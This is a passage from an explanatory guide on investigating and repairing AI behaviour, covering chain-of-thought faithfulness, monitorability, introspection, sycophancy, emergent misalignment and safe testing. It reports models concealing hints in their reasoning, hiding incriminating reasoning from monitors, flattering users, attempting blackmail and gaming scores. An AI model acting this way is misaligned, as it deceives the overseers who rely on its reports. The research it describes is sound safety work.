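| Jacobian lens | The activation tends to make certain words more likely | Compare with an unaffected version, then swap or remove the direction |
| Attribution graph | A possible path from one prompt to its answer | Change the features in the original model and try similar prompts |

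The first step is to find which inputs affected the decision. An attribution tool would have correctly identified missed payments as the reason the bank's customer lost the loan. It could not have revealed that the platform had started counting every late payment as missed, but it would have shown the bank which input to compare with the customer's records. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, argue more broadly that explanations of single predictions overlook earlier choices about data and set-up, and later quality checks.

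Once the maintainer has ruled out faults in the inputs and recent releases, the easiest test is to change the suspected input and rerun the model. If the model's answers vary between runs, the maintainer has to run it many times with and without the change and compare how often the behavior appears. Attribution is more useful when there are dozens of inputs and nobody knows which to change, because it can shorten the list.

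Work on activations should usually come later, since it needs the builder's access and often specialist staff. It should come earlier when somebody suspects that a model behaves differently under test, because rerunning the test may only produce the same reassuring answers. An investigator could use the lens on the doubtful conversations to find candidate directions, remove them and run the test again. Removing random directions in other runs would show whether the disturbance alone changes the behaviour.

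Suppose the maintainer of the flattering assistant finds that removing one direction from its activations makes praise less frequent. She has found part of the mechanism and perhaps a temporary fix. But she can't tell from the direction which part of the training produced the praise, so she still has to ask the trainers for their data and scores.

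## Asking the system to explain itself

The maintainer of the flattering assistant could also ask it why it praises people's questions. It might reply that the questions are unusually thoughtful. Users and journalists often ask language models to explain their behavior, and they get a reply within seconds, in plain English. But the assistant's reply may have nothing to do with the line in the prompt or the training examples that produced the praise.

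When asked to explain itself, the model writes its reply the way it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely to follow the conversation so far. Its training text is full of people giving reasons for what they did, so it usually produces a reason that a person might give. The model can draw on some of the numbers it computed for earlier words, but ordinary training doesn't check its explanations against those numbers.

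The model also lacks much of the relevant evidence. It can't look up its training data or the scores that raters gave its answers. If the user asks in a new conversation, the model usually can't see the reply it is being asked to explain, and if the company has since changed models, a different model answers. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Someone who asks "Did the company tell you to hide this?" may get a yes only because a yes fits the conversation.

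### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a false explanation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers had also traced the features active as the model produced 95, and found two routes running at the same time. One used rough sizes to put the sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route involves carrying a 1.

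An intervention on another prompt supports this account. In that prompt, the model used the same last-digit features to predict the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced them with the features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out carrying elsewhere. But the model's explanation clearly left out the rough estimate, which was half of what the researchers found.

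The model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written. It learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its parameters towards correct answers, and nothing in training made its explanations match its method. A teacher would find no mistake in the explanation, because it describes a valid way to add 36 and 59.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The model reads this passage as it writes the answer, so the passage can affect the answer in a way that an explanation written afterwards can't. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answered 95, it might have used that line. A maintainer should therefore look for the chain of thought in the logs before asking the model anything. Users may not have this option, because some products hide the chain of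 thought or show only a summary.

A model doesn't always use the steps it writes down. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step in its reasoning. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes said it had done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted number.

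*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a way to test, without examining the network, whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. If a maintainer changes a number halfway through the reasoning and the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

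### Hints that models used but didn't mention

Miles Turpin and colleagues developed a now common test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a hint favouring a particular answer to a question, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. According to Young, these hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

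Researchers now usually ask each question with and without a hint and count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

If 30 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate leaves out the other 70 answers, so it doesn't show how often the model follows hints.

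*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to use hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young then tested 12 models with published parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times after reading one of five written hints. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

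DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. He also scored the same reasoning a second way, using a program to search for phrases such as "the professor said" and three other language models to judge only the cases the program didn't match.

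| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
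| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model might write "the professor believes B" and then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reasoning that depends on the hint may not. Anyone who quotes a single faithfulness percentage should therefore also say how faithfulness was defined.

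Young also ran a rougher keyword search on the reasoning and the final answers separately. It found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt had asked them to select one option, and a short answer would leave out the reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will often miss an influence that the reasoning mentions.

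Some switches to the hinted answer may also be accidental. A model that changes its answer at random will choose the hinted option about a third of the time, and in those cases the hint had no influence that the reasoning could include. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method meant to make reasoning more faithful, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

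### Information from emails and files

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reasoning mentions information from tools as often as information from the user. The researchers gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's view.

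When an answer matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that view. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the same text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's view, although the 11 models tested on this could identify the view at least 80% of the time.

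Some matches were probably coincidences, although the researchers limited these by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Answers matched the user's view 58% of the time when the user supplied a summary and 43% when a tool supplied raw material. If models ignored the tool's text more often, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches in the tool cases, which could explain part of the gap.

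The researchers also told the models to state where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. The difference between user messages and tool results shrank in seven models but grew in four. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how tailored each answer was. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the evidence came from tools, the researchers detected no improvement from showing it the reasoning. A maintainer therefore can't rule out an email as a cause just because an agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

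### What a missing reason means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to the tests, because the usual score treats incomplete reasoning and false reasoning as the same failure. Reasoning is incomplete if the model leaves out the professor's hint but writes out a calculation that really led to its answer, and false if the model invents a calculation to reach the professor's answer.

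False reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. A model might answer yes both to "Is the first river longer than the second?" and to "Is the second river longer than the first?", with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for this kind of unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

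An incomplete chain of thought can still help an investigator. If a programming agent writes that it will skip a failing test, the maintainer has a lead she might never get from the finished code. She learns much less if the reasoning doesn't mention the test.

Newer models may give her fewer such leads. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its behaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack quotes the model card as describing "a substantial decrease".

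These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so the findings don't show that Astra conceals more in ordinary use. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts it quoted feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. A maintainer who relies on written reasoning should repeat the hint test on every new version.

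### When models report their internal states correctly

Models can sometimes describe what is happening inside them. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this ability by creating a known internal state in a model and asking the model about it. Researchers recorded the model's activations for a word, subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation. In that conversation, they told the model they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

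Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when researchers used the best layer and strength. It reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have detected the injection by reading its own text. When the researchers injected nothing, Anthropic's public models made no false reports in 100 trials. Some internal versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

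The results also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of runs without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to write that. It normally answered that the word was an accident. When they added the activations for "bread" to the conversation before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Adding them after the reply didn't have this effect, so the model must have used its earlier activations to answer. But in the published examples it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, so an answer can draw on a real internal state and still give a false explanation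 of it.

Jack Lindsey, the Anthropic researcher behind this work, told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the model's training had included no such task. That is a good reason not to treat 20% as a ceiling, as is the age of the models in the study, which are now more than a year old. Still, recognising an injected word is much simpler than explaining why a loan assistant recommended a refusal. The researchers could confirm only that the model had detected and named a concept, not its further descriptions, such as that a thought seemed "overly intense".

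### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on checkable explanations. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

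| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Predictions exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after the training | 83.4% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. The trained copy did much better than a different model with the same training, which suggests that it could use information about its own workings that the other model lacked.

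About one prediction in six was still wrong, and the task was narrow. The trained copy described the original model, whose parameters stayed fixed, so this isn't quite a model explaining itself. A maintainer who can remove the hint and rerun the model gets the correct answer directly. The method would be more useful for checking thousands of cases with less work, or for users who can't run experiments. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods.

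Trainers can also reward a model for mentioning hints in its reasoning. But the model could then learn to mention every hint, even those it ignores, and so falsely report that they influenced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures how often a model mentions a hint and how often it follows a wrong one. Comparing the two rates would help show whether the training changed how the model uses hints or only what it writes about them.

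OpenAI has tried training a model to admit faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 Thinking write a report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of runs on average. That is a share of all runs, including those in which it behaved well, so the share of faults it failed to admit was higher. Even when the model honestly admits breaking a rule, the maintainer still has to find out why it did so.

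### Checking what the model wrote

A maintainer should treat a model's explanation of itself as a hypothesis. It can suggest where to look first, and she can often check it quickly.

| The model's explanation | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| "The document said so." | Check the log to see whether that text reached the model, then remove the passage and rerun |
| "I ran the tests and they passed." | Find the tool call and its output in the log |
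| "My instructions told me to." | Read the system prompt from that date, delete the line and rerun |
| "The applicant had been in the job only a short time." | Check that the model received this fact, then change it and rerun |
| "I worked it out step by step." | Change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| "I was trained to be encouraging." | Ask the trainers for the examples and rewards, and compare models trained with and without them |

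She can also ask for the explanation several times, each in a fresh copy of the conversation. If the reasons contradict one another, they can't all be right. But agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because Claude might say every time that it carried the 1, even if it didn't.

Suppose an assistant tells a customer that the refund period is 60 days when it is 30, and later explains that it relied on the returns policy. If the log shows that the policy never reached the model, the explanation is false. If it did, the maintainer can run the conversation 20 times with the policy and 20 times without it. If the model gives the wrong period in 18 runs with the policy and 2 without, the policy text is very probably a cause, and she should look for an outdated or confusing line. If the numbers are 18 and 17, the policy makes little difference on its own. Another document might contain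 the same mistake, so she should also run the conversation with both removed.

A customer or journalist usually can't run this test. They can ask the company for the log, and until they see it they should describe the explanation only as text the model produced.

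## Correcting the behaviour and testing the explanation

Once the maintainer has traced the wrong refund period to an outdated line in the returns policy, she can delete the line in a minute. Most repairs take longer, and many quick ones hide a symptom without fixing its cause. Hiding the symptom can be right while the fault is harming people, as long as the investigation stays open.

### Corrections from quickest to slowest

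The times below are rough, and the first row assumes that the company has kept the earlier version.

| Correction | Who can make it | Rough time | Side effects | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | The provider, or a deployer that can still choose the old version | Minutes to a day | Users lose the update's improvements too | Removes a cause that came with the update, without identifying it |
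| Change a setting or threshold | Whoever controls it, often the deployer | Minutes to hours | Changes other people's results | Removes the cause only if the setting was the cause |
| Add a prompt instruction | A programmer at the provider or product company | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Can lower quality on unrelated tasks | Usually hides the symptom |
| Filter outputs | A programmer working on the product layer | Hours with an existing filter, weeks without | Blocks some good replies | Hides the symptom |
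| Fine-tune on better examples | A trainer, or a deployer if the provider sells fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | Can weaken other abilities | Changes the parameters, but the original cause may affect the next model |
| Remove a reward or data source | A trainer at the model's builder | Quick to edit, but no effect until the next training run | Loses whatever the reward or data did well | Removes the cause from future models |
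| Retrain | The model's builder | Weeks to months | High cost, and possibly new faults | Removes the cause if the trainers identified it correctly |

The order can vary, since a programmer can often edit a prompt faster than a company can return every server to an earlier version. Companies also combine quick and slow corrections, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins and removed the suspected reward from later training. Anthropic could reverse the three Claude Code changes without retraining because all three were in the product layer.

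When a fault is rare, a filter can block many more good replies than bad ones. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 contains the fault, and a filter catches 95% of those replies but also blocks 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it stops 95 of the 100 bad ones and about 999 good ones. Users lose more than ten good replies for every bad one the filter catches, so this filter makes sense only if the fault is serious.

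### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

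The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely.

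OpenAI's tests before release gave good results. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

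Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

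OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes might have combined to cause it, including changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI added that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

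The rollback removed every change at once, so it could not show which of these explanations was right. Trainers could separate the effects of feedback, memory and fresher data by building eight versions, one for each combination of the three. OpenAI's accounts report no such experiment. The new reward is a plausible cause, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the goblin reward, where researchers at least compared the scores of outputs with and without the creatures.

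OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It planned to let users choose among several default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy, which was probably the source of the goblins, so a company should test its corrections as carefully as any other change.

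### A health model with the wrong target

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested an explanation of a commercial model's behaviour by changing almost nothing except the suspected cause. American health systems used the model to choose patients for extra care. In the health system they examined, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed others with fairly high scores.

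The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off score, where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

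The model did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care and the way doctors treat Black patients both contribute to this gap. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

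If this diagnosis is right, changing the target should reduce the disparity even if the data and training method stay the same. The researchers trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
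|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target made a large difference to who would get help, but the model that found the most illness was worse at finding expensive patients.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the target with a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. If the main problem had been too few Black patients in the data or a flaw in the training process, changing the target should have made much less difference.

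This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, although it doesn't explain the remaining 16%. Some of that may be because the new target still included cost. The measure of success was also imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. The experiment used past records, so it doesn't show whether the new scores would make patients healthier.

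### Finding a fact and changing it

The developers of the health model could see its target and replace it. With a large language model, a maintainer may hope to find the part of the network that holds a wrong fact and correct it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a fact is held helps to correct it.

They used a method called causal tracing on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". When researchers add random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run back into a few neighbouring layers at a time and see how much of the probability returns:

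tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A large tracing effect in some layers suggests that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues measured tracing effects for 652 facts. They also used ROME, an editing method that alters the parameters of one layer, to make the model give a new, false answer about each fact. If location mattered for editing, edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

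The tracing results barely helped predict how well the edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. In variations of the experiment, such as erasing a fact, tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

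These were short English facts in small, old models, so the result may not apply to a habit like flattery in a current model. Still, a maintainer who edits the layer she suspects and sees the fault disappear has not confirmed that the fault came from there. She should try the same edit in other layers. If it works equally well in all of them, its success in the layer she suspected is no evidence for her explanation, though the edit may still be a useful repair.

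### Repairing unwanted traits

OpenAI's researchers had more success with a trait that spread through a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues had found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

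Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, such answers became less common. Both results were what they would expect if the feature contributed to the misaligned behaviour.

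The researchers then tried two repairs on the model trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case, and fine-tuning it on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Health advice mainly suppressed the malicious answers. After somewhat longer training, the model repaired with it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some unwanted behaviours had not fully returned to normal within 180 training steps.

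The toxic persona feature could also give an early warning. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples, its activity rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no malicious answers in the behavioural test. Such answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Wang and colleagues caution that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. They don't claim that other unwanted behaviours will be as easy to reverse.

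Some researchers have tried to stop the trait from forming. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) aims to block features linked to misalignment during fine-tuning, and keeps its sparse autoencoder fixed while the model changes. This makes the features easy to track, but the model might learn the same behaviour through directions that the fixed autoencoder represents badly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two published penalties that had similar problems. The model had got around one penalty by the second pass through the training data, and under the other, training produced the trait along different directions. Completely removing the relevant directions worked better, and the trait did not return in a second pass. Two passes are a short test, though, and a maintainer who uses such a method should measure the behaviour as well as the blocked feature.

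AI systems can now search for repairs too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that used fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applies a similar idea to ten faults, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy.

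For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. They could continue for up to 48 hours and had about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They aimed to improve three to five tests of the fault at once. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

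They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *k* results and takes the *k*th root. If a method scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0, its ordinary average is 0.4 but its geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving the scores on two tests and ignoring the third.

For all ten faults, the agents' highest-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on larger models, and they did better than the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations. The researchers rejected any method that clearly weakened general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. Agents that practised on only one test did not find repairs that worked more widely.

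The best automated methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. But the humans had to propose a method without trying it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Human teams make the same mistake when they rerun a test until it passes.

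These results suggest that searching for repairs could soon save trainers a lot of work, at least when good tests of the fault already exist. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The agents did not need to know why a model had a fault, so a trainer could use such a method to make an assistant less flattering without learning whether the flattery came from the user ratings or the fine-tuning examples.

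### Predicting the result of a repair

To test an explanation with a repair, the maintainer should write down what will change and what will stay the same before she sees any results. In the bank's loan complaint, the explanation was that the update counted missed payments in a new way. If an engineer restores the old rule, which counted only payments more than 30 days late, and changes nothing else, three customers who each earn 40 thousand should get these scores.

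| Late payments | Score before the repair | Predicted score after it |
|---|---|---|
| One by two months, one by four days | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Two by two months | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lowering the approval threshold would not test the explanation, because it would not change any scores. If the second customer's score changes after the repair, the engineer has probably changed something else as well. Checking the second customer's row is as useful as checking the first, though people who want a complaint resolved may never think to do it.

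Predictions for a language model have to be ranges. Suppose the trainer thinks that a reward based on user ratings raised the share of questions the assistant praises from 4% to 12%. She could predict that a model trained without the reward will praise between 3% and 6% of questions and that its accuracy will change by less than one percentage point. She should also say what result would count against her explanation, such as a rate that stays above 10%.

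She also needs an otherwise identical model trained with the reward, because retraining alone can change the rate by chance. Several runs of each kind would be better, if practical. If praise falls but the model also becomes curt and stops thanking people, the reward may have affected friendliness in general, and she has to revise her explanation even though the complaint is resolved.

As a related precaution, Chen and colleagues required each automated researcher to describe its method, data and reasons in a short paper before it saw the results, and did not let it change the paper afterwards. A maintainer could do the same with a dated note that includes her predicted numbers.

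### How many clean tests are enough

After a repair, the maintainer may run 1,000 tests and find no faults. This doesn't show that the fault rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

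(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A thousand clean tests therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the maintainer needs about 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and she needs about 47,000 tests with no other failure. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a product that handles a million conversations a day would have 100 faulty ones daily.

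Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives fewer than 30,000 independent tests. If the fault depends mostly on the prompt, the repeated runs add little, and the result is closer to 300 clean tests, with an upper bound of 1%. If a program that looks for the fault misses half the cases, the upper bound doubles to about 6 ÷ *n*, so the maintainer should first try the program on replies that she knows are faulty.

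She also has to use new tests for the final count. If she adjusts the repair until it passes a set of 30,000 prompts, that set no longer gives a fair estimate for other prompts. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from their agents for this reason.

### When tests differ from ordinary use

The 3 ÷ *n* rule applies only to the kind of conversation in the test. Suppose all 30,000 prompts are single questions, but 10% of real conversations are long and draw on the assistant's memory. If the fault appears in 1% of those long conversations and nowhere else, the tests will all be clean, but the overall rate will be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the rate the maintainer thought she had ruled out.

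The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on its blackmail rate, but the altered model attempted it in 7.2% of runs. The altered model isn't a perfect guide to behaviour in real use, but the original bound was clearly too low for a model that doesn't recognise the test.

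Real use also changes over time. People find new tasks for an assistant, and a programmer may add a tool or memory feature after testing. The maintainer can draw test prompts from recent logs, where privacy rules allow, and include long conversations, other languages and the full product layer. She should count the results for each group separately.

A gradual release provides evidence that laboratory tests can't. The company might give the repaired version to a random 1% of users and compare their conversations with everyone else's over the same days. With 300,000 independent conversations a day, it would take ten days to collect 30,000 from the repaired version. Whoever has the authority to roll back the release should agree beforehand on the fault rate that would end the trial.

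## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A lender that has carefully tested and repaired its loan model may still refuse thousands of people, and many will ask why. The applicant in the earlier example earns 30 thousand, has missed 2 payments and scores −1.3, below the 0 needed for approval. The lender could give this applicant the formula, a list of reasons, or an account of what would have changed the result. The explanation the applicant is entitled to depends mainly on where they live.

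| Rule | Who must answer | When | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data | The person asks about a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person believes that a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
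| US Regulation B, § 1002.9 | The lender | It refuses credit, whether a person or a program decided | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

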